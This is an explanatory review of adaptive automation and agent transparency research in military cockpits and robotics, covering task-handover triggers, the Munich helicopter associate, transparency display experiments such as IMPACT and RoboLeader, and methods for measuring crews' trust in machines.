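A workload model adds up the demands of the tasks the crew is doing or about to do. It can predict a peak in workload and needs no sensors on the body. But a simple model gives the same score to a rested veteran and an exhausted novice, and any model's estimate will be wrong if it misidentifies the crew's tasks.

Combining triggers can cover some of these gaps. For instance, a model might predict a peak in workload and the crew member's heart rate might confirm it. The designer then needs a rule for when the triggers disagree. Requiring all of them to agree delays help, while acting on any one of them brings help too often. The crew may also find it harder to work out why the machine has just taken a task.

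### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose software scores a pilot's workload from 0 to 100 every 10 seconds, and handling the radio adds 15 points. The software takes over the radio when the score rises above 70 and returns it when the score falls below 50. The table compares this rule with a single threshold of 70, using invented numbers.

| Seconds | Score without the radio | One threshold at 70 | Take above 70, return below 50 |
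|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 65: pilot keeps it | 65: pilot keeps it |
| 10 | 58 | 73: machine takes it | 73: machine takes it |
| 20 | 60 | 60: machine returns it | 60: machine keeps it |
| 30 | 59 | 74: machine takes it | 59: machine keeps it |
| 40 | 57 | 57: machine returns it | 57: machine keeps it |
| 50 | 56 | 71: machine takes it | 56: machine keeps it |
| 60 | 48 | 48: machine returns it | 48: machine returns it |
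| 70 | 46 | 61: pilot keeps it | 61: pilot keeps it |

With one threshold, the software switches the radio between the pilot and the machine six times in a minute, although the pilot's other work hardly varies for most of that time. Taking the radio away lowers the pilot's workload score by 15 points, which triggers the software to give it back. With two thresholds, the radio switches only twice. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats also use it to avoid switching too often.

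The gap has to be larger than the load the task adds. When the software returns the radio at just under 50, the score rises to just under 65, which is still below 70. If the radio added 25 points, the score would rise to nearly 75 and the software would immediately take the radio back. Even at a true score of 65, a measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 points would push about one reading in six above 70. Designers can average several readings or make the machine keep a task for a minimum time, but averaging delays help when the workload really jumps. If the gap is very wide, the machine keeps the radio long after the pilot could handle it, and the pilot loses track of the conversation.

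### From the Pilot's Associate to Playbook

In the early 1980s the US Air Force began developing the Pilot's Associate, software to help a fighter pilot manage information and automation. It used the pilot's actions and the situation to infer what the pilot was trying to do. It could rearrange the displays and suggest plans without being asked, and it could carry out actions the pilot had authorised beforehand. Miller and Dorneich (2006) count more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries that later used the approach, and conservatively estimate their combined cost at $240 million.

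The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate extended the idea to the two-person crew of an attack helicopter in the 1990s. Without being asked, it could open display pages, remove symbols, pan and zoom the map, and move tasks between the two pilots and itself. If it inferred the crew's intentions incorrectly, it could open the wrong page at a bad moment. A small display therefore listed what the system was doing and what it inferred each pilot was doing, and the pilots could correct it by pressing a button. Pilots who used the system in full-mission simulations generally found these functions useful.

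Miller, who worked on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, later developed an approach called Playbook, in which the crew acts first. The name comes from sports, where teammates who have learned the same plays can start a complicated manoeuvre when they hear its name. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) applied the approach to teams of uncrewed vehicles in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. A pilot might call a play for searching a valley, assign two drones to it and forbid them to cross the river. The software then works out the routes, heights and search order. A pilot with more time could set some of these details by hand.

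Miller and Parasuraman argue that this kind of delegation requires the person and the machine to divide each task into the same smaller tasks. If both divide "search the valley" into the same steps, the pilot can delegate the whole search or only one step. Playbook does nothing until someone calls a play, so it is an almost pure example of adaptable automation.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They used plays, set waypoints by hand, or did both. They performed best when they could mix the two, though their workload rose slightly. Flexible interfaces helped people in charge of four robots but gave no advantage with eight, which suggests that choosing how to delegate takes attention that a busy operator may not have. When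 Playbook has no suitable play, the operator has to use manual control or call the nearest play, which may not be close enough.

### The Munich helicopter associate

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich returned to a machine that acts without being asked, but designed it to intervene as late as possible. Their associate system supports the two pilots of a military transport helicopter, whose commander also directs several reconnaissance drones. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) explains how the system determines when to act.

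The associate stores a list of every task a crew might do. It infers what each pilot is doing from where they look, what they press and what they say. Each task has eight ratings for the mental resources it needs, such as seeing where things are, listening to words, or using the hands. The software combines the ratings of simultaneous tasks and adds a penalty when they compete for the same resource, so reading two maps at once counts as harder than reading a map while listening to the radio. It also runs the mission plan forward to predict peaks in workload. An overdue task, a predicted peak or a sudden event, such as a new threat, can trigger an intervention.

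The associate then adjusts how much it does. If the pilots have missed a problem but can deal with it, the associate only points it out on a display. If the problem would overload them, the associate simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution they can accept with one button or by having the planning software do more. It takes over a task completely only if the crew cannot cope and the risk is high.

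In one simulated mission, the commander was busy with one drone and forgot to send another to scout the next part of the route. The associate predicted a workload peak and had the planning software propose the missing task. Because the task was urgent, the associate itself accepted the proposal. In another mission, a pilot took off in a heavily loaded helicopter with enemy troops approaching and didn't start the after-take-off checklist, which switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate completed it. The pilot rated the associate 6 out of 7 for helpfulness and 5 out of 7 for how clear it was what the associate had done.

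Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 interventions with the military pilots who had experienced them. The pilots felt supported in 84% of cases, thought 87% of the interventions were useful, and considered the timing right in 78%. The associate took away too much work in 11% of cases and did too little in 14%. Brand and Schulte also report that it saved the helicopter from total loss several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment.

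The pilots welcomed most of the help, but these results do not show how many accidents it prevented. Only a few pilots took part, and none flew the missions without the associate for comparison. Some might have lowered the landing gear themselves a second later, and others might have forgotten it because they had come to expect the associate to catch their mistakes.

### Asking first or taking over

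Vogl and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared software that asks before taking over a task with software that takes over without asking. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: keeping a moving circle on target, managing fuel, responding to warning lights and retuning radios. A workload model gave each of 192 combinations of these tasks a score. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose automation would reduce workload most. When the score fell below a lower threshold, it picked a task to return to the aviator.

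In half of the missions, the software suggested a change by lighting a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other half, the software made the change itself, and the aviators could neither refuse it nor move a task on their own. Aviators understood the situation better when they made the decision. On questions scored from 0 to 1, their comprehension with a plain display averaged 0.85 when they decided and 0.70 when the software did. With a panel that showed the workload estimate, the averages were 0.82 and 0.57. But they were somewhat worse at reporting details, such as which lights were on, when they decided. Their ratings of overall workload barely differed, which weakens the argument that deciding is too much of a burden. However, the software had already chosen the task for them, so they had less to work out than someone who must also choose which task to delegate.

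Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the aviators' trust was better calibrated when the aviators themselves decided. The main evidence is that they spent less time looking at tasks the machine was doing. With the workload panel on, for example, the share of looking time spent on automated fuel management fell from 33% to 14%. Their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly differed. Less checking is a sign of greater reliance, but the automation's target score was only 80% on most tasks, so some of the checking they gave up may have been worthwhile.

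In STAR-SKY, a simulator built for research on sharing tasks between pilots and AI, the AI also needs the pilot's approval before it takes over the flying. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, struck ground targets, refuelled in the air and avoided missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that recommended taking over and waited for them to accept or reject.

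| Mode | Performance | Strikes missed | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot switched on by the participant | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommends, participant decides | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

Paul and colleagues see these figures as support for dynamic task allocation, but report neither the number of participants nor a significance test. The averages are consistent with eight missions in each mode, which would mean four people flying each mode twice. With three targets per mission, the difference between 12.5% and 8.3% would be one missed strike out of 24. The AI may also have done better because it could fly the aircraft to its next goal, while the autopilot controlled only height and heading. If participants flew the modes in the order listed, they also had the most practice when they reached the AI in each round. The study is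 therefore weak evidence about who should start a handover.

### Losing track of who has the task

Mode confusion happens when a crew is wrong about what the automation is doing. The pilot may think the machine is handling the radio when it has just handed it back, so nobody answers a call. Or the pilot and the machine may both steer to avoid the same threat. Every transfer of a task creates another chance for this confusion, which is a further reason to avoid a trigger that keeps switching tasks back and forth.

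The pilots in Munich understood which kind of intervention the associate had made in only 78% of the 45 cases, although a synthetic voice announced the tasks it had taken over and a display listed them. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in advance. When human pilots pass the controls to each other, one says "you have control" and the other replies "I have control". A machine can similarly continue a task until the crew confirms that they have taken it back.

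Letting the crew make the change is another remedy. Part of the comprehension test in the Army experiment covered which tasks the machine had recently been doing. Aviators who had flipped the switches themselves had an obvious advantage on that part, and this knowledge prevents mode confusion.

A permanent display of who is doing what should also help, if the crew has time to read it. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving the workload panel off in busy phases, but their experiment as a whole is a weak basis for doing so. They conclude that aviators handled the four tasks together and anticipated events better without the panel, but their own averages were better with it. Multitasking scores were 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it, and anticipation scores were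 0.72 and 0.54 with it and 0.21 and 0.36 without it. Comprehension was lower with the panel on.

### Keeping the crew in charge

A machine that takes over tasks without being asked can also make decisions the crew wanted to make themselves. The Munich commander was glad that the associate had sent the drone, but another commander might have left that part of the route unscouted on purpose, to avoid alerting the enemy. Vogl and colleagues propose that the machine ask first by default and take over only in emergencies such as an imminent collision. After taking over, it should explain why and let the crew take the task back quickly. They acknowledge the opposing argument that a forced takeover may be the only protection for a pilot who has passed out or is too overloaded to answer.

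Some tasks should stay with the crew no matter how busy it gets. In the wingman example, an overloaded pilot is slow to identify contacts and approve shots, so an adaptive system might hand those tasks to the machine. Under the definitions in Directive 3000.09, letting the wingman choose and attack its own targets would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one mid-flight. Designers can prevent this by listing the tasks that no trigger may move to the machine. The system could relieve the pilot of navigation or the radio instead.

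Crews can also set the machine's limits themselves. Miller (2005) proposed delegation as a basis for adaptive systems in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*. Before take-off, a crew might allow the machine to take over the radio whenever it predicts an overload, but require it to ask before changing the route. The machine can then act quickly within limits the crew already knows.

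The crew also needs protection when the machine gives tasks back. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an hour of planning for a strike on an air defence network. In their equations, the AI's authority grows with the human's trust and their shared understanding, and shrinks as the situation becomes more uncertain. The AI's authority rose gradually at first, then collapsed when trust collapsed. The simulation involved no real people, and it assumes that mental load falls faster when the person does more of the work by hand, which is backwards for a busy cockpit. Still, a rule that withdraws the machine whenever uncertainty rises would return work to a crew just as their own job became harder. A safer design would give back one task at a time, starting while the crew still had spare capacity.

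## Designing what the machine tells the crew

However tasks move between crew and machine, the crew depends on displays to know what the machine is doing. Showing more information can help people catch a mistake, but they have to read it, often while doing something else. The Munich pilots sometimes misunderstood what the associate had done, even though a display and a voice announced it. Designers therefore have to work out which information helps a crew accept good advice and overrule bad advice.

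### Actions, reasons, outcomes and uncertainty

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the SAT model for the US Army. It sorts what a display can show into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. Some later experiments treat uncertainty as a separate level.

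Suppose the uncrewed wingman from the earlier example changes its search area. This table shows how an invented message about the change could grow.

| Level | What the message adds | What the pilot can now check |
|---|---|---|
| 1: action | Leaving the west valley to search the east valley | Whether this fits the mission |
| 2: reason | Cloud blocks the camera's view of the west valley | Whether there is any cloud there |
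| 3: outcome | Search ends in 9 minutes, with fuel for 20 more | Whether that is soon enough |
| Uncertainty | Wind could stretch the search to 15 minutes; the last report on missile sites in the east valley is six hours old | Whether anyone has a newer report |

A pilot who reads only the first line can't object unless they already know a reason to avoid the east valley. If the second line is included, a pilot who sees clear sky over the west valley can guess that the camera has iced over.

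In Endsley's theory, people must perceive and understand a situation before they can anticipate events. The levels of the SAT model depend less on one another, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. In a 2017 review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

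Chen and colleagues judge transparency by whether operators accept the machine's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones. They do not expect transparency to raise trust in general, since a display that exposes an unreliable machine should lower it. They also note that an operator may rightly reject a bad plan but replace it with another bad one. To avoid that, the operator needs to see the likely outcome of their own plan as well as the machine's.

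### What each side should know about the other

In 2013 Joseph Lyons published a broader account of what people and robots should know about each other, which Bhaskara describes in detail. People should know what the robot is for, what it is doing and how well, how it makes decisions, and how it senses its surroundings. For example, a robot might locate emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over if someone tampers with the sensors. If the robot can override an order, the operator should know in advance when it might.

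Lyons also wanted the robot to monitor the people and show them its conclusions. It should track who is responsible for each task and display this to the crew. It should also detect when a person is tired or distressed, and raise an alert or offer to take on more tasks. Detecting these states has the same measurement problems as the physiological triggers described earlier, but showing the estimate at least lets an overloaded pilot see that the machine has rated them as coping.

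A crew can learn a robot's purpose and methods in training, so the display doesn't have to show them during a mission, which leaves room for information that changes in flight.

The 2018 review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extended the SAT model in a similar direction. In the new version, the person and the machine share their goals, reasoning and predictions with each other, and the person can intervene in the machine's decisions. The machine's goals, reasoning and predictions also affect one another. If a vehicle meets an obstacle, its predicted arrival changes, which may lead it to choose another route or destination. A display therefore has to update all three together, or the crew may see a new plan with an outdated reason for it.

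The two-way version was still a proposal when the review appeared. The experiments the review covers, from three American research programmes, mostly tested explanations from the machine that the person could read but not reply to.

### Watching a robotic mule

The first programme studied the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule described earlier. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students watch the robot cross a map and answer questions about it, using one of three displays, with 15 students for each display. The simplest had four icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's resources: battery, mechanical parts, communications and perception. The second added coloured zones for shelling, jamming and difficult ground to show why a resource had dropped. The third also showed predicted resources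 and faded any zone for which the robot's information was uncertain.

Boyce and colleagues compared all three displays on four questions, and the groups scored almost the same, at 78%, 78% and 76%. When asked why a resource had dropped, the groups scored 31%, 86% and 79%, but Boyce and colleagues left that question out of the three-way comparison because the simplest display did not contain the answer. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

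Trust rose over the session only in the group with the second display, from 57.2 to 60.7 on the questionnaire. In the group with the third display, it fell from 61.5 to 60.1. The two groups ended with nearly the same level of trust, and their trends differed largely because they started at different levels. This is weak evidence that showing predictions and uncertainty lowers trust.

In a second experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, every participant used four displays, and only the fourth showed uncertainty. The 2018 review reports that people trusted the robot most and best predicted its future state when the display showed the robot's status, reasons and predictions. Adding uncertainty gave no further benefit, and workload stayed about the same across the four displays.

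The results for comprehension were less clear. Under the SAT model, reasons should help people understand what the robot is doing, and predictions should help them anticipate what it will do next. But according to Bhaskara, the only significant difference was that people understood the robot better when predictions were added to status and reasons. Perhaps a reason is easier to understand when people can see what it leads to. Designers should not assume that each level of display improves the matching level of awareness.

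Participants in both experiments watched the robot but never had to accept or overrule its decisions, so the results cannot show whether anyone relied on it appropriately. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015) describes a similar experiment in which people who saw more information reported more trust, and concludes that the display is effective for calibrating trust. But the experiment did not show that people trusted the robot less when it deserved less trust, which that conclusion requires.

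### Choosing between two plans

The second programme, IMPACT, developed software that recommends plays for teams of uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) used a laboratory version to test whether people could tell good recommendations from bad ones. College students directed the vehicles through eight missions with each of three displays. For each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

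The first display showed only the plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in text and in a chart whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered. The third also showed what was uncertain, for instance that fog might affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount. The table uses Bhaskara's reported rates and gains, and the last column combines them, weighted by the number of missions in which Plan A was right or wrong.

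| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Chose correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Seeing the machine's reasons helped people both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Seeing its uncertainty mostly helped them reject wrong plans, perhaps because they then rechecked the intelligence messages. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

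But the software was wrong unusually often, so doubting it helped. If Plan A were wrong only once in 50 missions, the same warnings could lead people to reject many more good plans than bad ones.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar base-defence task but added predictions and uncertainty one at a time. All the displays gave reasons. The second added predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first. The third also showed what was uncertain and what the plan assumed instead, for example that the time needed to search for a man was unknown and the plan assumed a quick search. According to the 2018 review, people performed best with the third display and did not find it more work, but they took significantly longer to respond.

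In an early report of this work, the third display had the lowest usability ratings, but Bhaskara notes that the report included too few statistics to show whether the difference was significant. If the difference was significant, asking crews which display they preferred would have led designers to drop the one that worked best.

### The extra line in the convoy experiment

In the third programme, software called RoboLeader helped one operator manage a convoy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used it to test whether explanations make people less complacent. In the first experiment, 60 people aged 18 to 32 each guided three vehicles through a simulated city on three missions. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered messages from a commander. RoboLeader suggested a detour six times per mission, and two of the six were wrong. Participants could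 spot the wrong ones from the commander's messages, which might report that a hazard had cleared.

One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog. A third saw both, along with how old the report behind the reason was, such as one hour or six.

The second group accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the others. The third group did not do significantly better than the first. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, summarised the results as showing that succinct explanations reduced misuse while superfluous information hurt performance.

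A short reason plausibly helps, and Mercado's results fit this. The claim that more information brought complacency back is less certain, for three reasons. First, Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but people confused by the extra line will also accept them. The researchers planned to use decision time to help distinguish complacency from confusion, since complacent people should decide faster. But Bhaskara, reviewing earlier papers on the convoy task, reports that decision times did not differ between the groups.

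Second, participants were told that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so anyone in doubt had a good reason to accept it. Third, it is unclear whether overall performance suffered. The 2018 review describes the third group as performing worse than the second. Bhaskara counts correct acceptances and correct rejections together, and reports no difference between those two groups and only a marginal advantage for the second group over the first.

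It is also wrong to call the age of a report "superfluous". Fog seen six hours ago may have cleared, and an operator deciding whether to take a detour would want to know that. But a bare number of hours leaves a busy person to work out what it implies. The experiment is a reason to be careful with ambiguous information, but it doesn't show whether a clearer message, such as a note that the fog report is probably out of date, would have helped.

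In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, the map showed hazards on both routes. Explanations had little effect on complacency overall, probably because people could compare the routes themselves. Results depended more on the individual. When the display gave reasons, people with low scores on a complacency questionnaire performed better than those with high scores. Lee and See cite the opposite result, in which high scorers caught more failures, so an armed force would be unwise to choose operators by such a questionnaire.

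### Higher trust, better reliance and better results

The experiments show that transparency can bring higher trust, better-calibrated reliance or better mission performance without bringing all three, though researchers often treat them as a single benefit.

| Experiment | Where reported trust was highest | Where reliance was best |
|---|---|---|
| Boyce and colleagues | About equal with the two fuller displays | Not measured |
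| Mercado and colleagues | With reasons and uncertainty | With reasons and uncertainty |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | With reasons and the report's age | With reasons only |

In Mercado's experiment, trust and reliance improved together. But in the convoy experiment, the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also reported the least trust, although the differences in trust were slight. This group had seen RoboLeader's reasons and could tell that some were wrong. A designer who chose a display by a trust questionnaire would have rejected the one that led people to accept the fewest wrong suggestions.

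Better reliance does not guarantee a better mission either, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. In this invented example, explanations make the crew readier to accept all of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice refused | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 60 |
| **Total mistakes** | **220** | **105** |

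The explanations cut mistakes by more than half, but they also make the crew accept wrong advice 50% more often. That may be worthwhile if the machine recommends parking places for supply trucks, but if it recommends targets, 20 more wrong acceptances could be a disaster. Experimenters should report how often crews accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject right advice, as Mercado's team did.

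Few of these experiments measured how well a mission went. An earlier route-planning study by Wright and others, which Bhaskara reviews, came closer. In its second experiment, participants guided soldiers and a robot from checkpoint to checkpoint, trying to save fuel and battery power. They used less fuel when the display explained the routes than when it only showed them. Adding a forecast of how each route would affect supplies made them use more fuel than with the explanation alone. Battery use showed no such differences.

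### Showing that the machine is unsure

People misjudge probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a chance of success that rises from 95% to 99%. The change looks small, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. They recommend ranges instead of single figures, pictures instead of numbers where possible, and training in how to read extreme values.

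In an air traffic control experiment that Bass and colleagues published in 2013, colours and symbols showing the likely error in an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than a single probability from the software did, even when the software explained that probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not make people significantly more accurate. The Autonomous Squad Member's display also showed uncertainty visually. One solid red block beside one faint block meant that the robot would use at least a little of a resource and might use a moderate amount.

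An icon can carry too much information to be read easily. De Visser and colleagues designed one that used panels, colours and positions to show five kinds of evidence about trust and risk. Chen and colleagues objected that it had too many combinations to remember and that two icons with different meanings could look almost the same.

Their advice to present military outcomes as chances of success is more doubtful. They base it on research showing that people take bigger risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. But a pilot deciding whether to shoot should think about the loss. If a contact can only be a hostile aircraft or an airliner, "95% likely to be hostile" means the same as "a one in 20 chance of being an airliner", and the second wording makes the consequences of a mistake harder to ignore. The display could show both.

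Any such figure also has to be accurate. If a machine labels contacts as "90% certain" to be hostile but only 70% of them are, the label will make the crew overconfident. Testers can check this by counting how many contacts with the same label the machine identified correctly.

### What explanations cost

Explanations take time to read. In the route-planning study, people spent longer at each checkpoint when the display gave reasons. The experiments probably understate how much this delay matters. In the convoy experiment, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided, whereas a real convoy would keep moving towards the hazard.

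The evidence on workload is mixed. Mercado, Stowers and Boyce all found no significant increase. But in an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, cited in the 2018 review, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, yet slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The workload panel that Vogl and colleagues gave to Army aviators also had mixed effects.

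Designers can reduce how much the crew has to read by showing the software's reasons graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map on which vehicles that can reach a target sooner have larger icons, and unsuitable vehicles are fainter. An operator who wonders why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle can see at a glance that the vehicle lacks the right equipment. A similar design shows fuel as a row of blocks with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel, so a plan that needs too much fuel visibly crosses the line.

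A more serious danger is that an explanation will persuade people to accept a wrong answer. The IMPACT experiments provide little evidence about this, because the information supporting Mercado's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. An accurate explanation can also mislead. Software might recommend a drone because it is in fact the fastest available, when the commander mainly needs one that nobody will hear.

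RoboLeader's reasons were useful because people could compare them with other information. If the display gave fog as the reason and the commander had just reported clear skies, the operator could see the conflict. An air defence officer who is told that a contact "matches a hostile profile" has little to check.

Since Bhaskara's review, experiments have generally found that greater transparency helps people use automated advice more accurately, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Many used tasks like Mercado's, in which a person selects uncrewed vehicles or approves a plan. The case for transparency is therefore strongest when people have a few options to compare and some information of their own to judge them by, and it is weaker for a pilot under missile attack. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, note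 that time pressure can make people use automated advice less accurately and feel that their workload is heavier. Designers should test a display under the time pressure crews will face when using it.

### Always, on request or only when unsure

A designer can keep information on the screen permanently, leave it for the crew to call up, or have the machine show it only when it is unsure. For the fighter pilot and the wingman, a first draft might look like this:

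| When to show it | Information |
|---|---|
| Always | What the wingman is doing and will do next; which tasks it has; the evidence for any target it proposes |
| On request | Reasons for routine choices such as routes; rejected plans; past performance |
| When unsure | What the wingman doubts, what it has assumed, and what would settle the matter |

Permanently displayed information should be brief, because each item competes with the others for the pilot's attention. The wingman's current tasks belong on the permanent display because a pilot who is wrong about who is responsible for a task will not think to ask. The evidence for a target also belongs there, because the pilot needs it before approving any shot.

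Showing information only on request keeps the screen clear, but it helps only those who suspect a problem and have time to look into it. A pilot who trusts the wingman too much is the least likely to ask for its reasons. On-request information therefore suits choices that the pilot can reverse later, such as a search pattern.

Showing uncertainty only when it arises seems to make the best use of a pilot's attention only if the machine can detect its own mistakes. In an invented example, the wingman identifies 1,000 contacts and gets 50 wrong. It marks 150 as uncertain, including 30 of the 50 mistakes. The pilot then has only 150 contacts to examine, and one in five of them is a mistake. But the other 20 mistakes are among the 850 unmarked contacts, and a pilot who has learned to take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety will probably miss them.

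The designer could lower the threshold so that the wingman marks more contacts, but the pilot would then get more false warnings and might start to ignore them. Distinguishing "checked and confident" from "not checked" on the display also helps, since both would otherwise appear as no warning. Neither change will reveal a mistake that the machine is confident about, so for weapon release the pilot should see the evidence every time, however sure the machine is.

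## Measuring trust and reliance

Testers have to measure a crew's trust, its reliance, or both to find out whether a display, a training course or a new division of tasks has helped. They can question crew members, watch how they use the machine, or record where they look and how their bodies react. Different measures taken from the same people on the same mission often give conflicting results.

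### What questionnaires capture

Propensity scales measure dispositional trust, so people can fill them in before they have used a machine. The US Army has used one called the Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire, in which people rate six statements from 1 to 5. The score does not measure how much a pilot trusts a particular autonomous wingman.

Jian and colleagues published a checklist in 2000 for measuring trust in a particular system. People usually fill it in just after using the system, rating 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements, such as "the system is deceptive", express distrust, and the other seven express trust. Some researchers combine all 12 ratings into one score.

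Combining ratings of trust and distrust into one score may be a mistake. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, analysed the answers that seven soldiers gave after missions in an armoured vehicle simulator. Ratings of the distrust statements tended to rise and fall together (an average correlation of 0.32), as did ratings of the trust statements (0.52), but the two sets were unrelated (−0.02). Crowell and colleagues see this as support for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. The wording could also explain the result, if people answer negative statements less carefully. Either way, a soldier who finds a robot both capable and worrying gets nearly the same middling combined score as one who has no opinion.

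Kristin Schaefer designed the Trust Perception Scale, published in 2016, to measure people's trust in robots. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot is, for example, dependable, predictable or responsive. Percentages are easier to compare with a robot's actual record than agreement on a 7-point scale. But some items may not apply to a given robot, and researchers have to decide how to handle the missing answers. In one experiment with the 14-item version, anyone who marked every item "not applicable" received a starting trust score of 50%, so having no opinion counted as half trust.

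*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes surveying soldiers before a mission so that leaders can correct too much or too little trust. It also warns against relying on surveys alone. People may give the answer they think others want, and they may remember a mission differently once they know how it ended. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists both problems and adds that surveys tend to treat trust as fixed.

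Researchers often defend a scale by its internal consistency, meaning how closely people's answers to its items agree. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a consistency of 0.89, out of a maximum of 1, for an adapted version of Schaefer's scale, but cautions that a scale filled in afterwards may miss changes during the task. High consistency also doesn't prove that the items measure trust, because people may just be answering the same question several times. In one flight simulator experiment, some of the scale's positive items had correlations as high as 0.98.

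Changing a scale's wording or dropping items can also undo its validation, as *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns about the Jian checklist. Yet a general scale may not suit a weapon. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a US Army programme that gathered trust data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top wargame to live firing. The researchers wrote a new survey for armed drones and four-legged robots. It asked soldiers to choose between the machine and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

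Mezzacappa and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways. Three of the four resulting groups concerned whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but came out with a negative sign. The researchers concluded that the survey might not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once. The analysis covered only 67 soldiers across three events, so the question groups may not be stable.

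A questionnaire is useful for judging a change only if its scores move when trust does. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) tested this for human-machine teams, because surveys developed for human teams or for automation may miss what is particular to a mixed team. Its results are best read with the corrigendum in the same volume. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage task and found all three equally sensitive. If that holds in a cockpit, testers lose little by using a single question, which they can ask far more often.

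### Ratings during the mission

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people rate their trust while directing four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Their measure, the Continuous Online Numerical Score, is a single rating from 1 to 5 that stays on the screen. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, and people pressed a key to raise, lower or keep their score.

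In a study by Hartzler and colleagues, software suggested flight paths, switching between good and poor suggestions every three minutes. People could accept or reject each suggestion with or without reading it first. They accepted more suggestions unread when their latest trust rating was high, and the researchers concluded that the rating is a valid way to measure trust and predict behaviour.

This conclusion rests on little evidence. People read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding. Of the sets they didn't read, they rejected 96 and accepted only 23. The statistical test counted every response separately, although many came from the same person. The ratings did not correlate meaningfully with how well people did on the task. People also ignored the prompts so often that researchers had to remind them aloud, which may have added to their workload.

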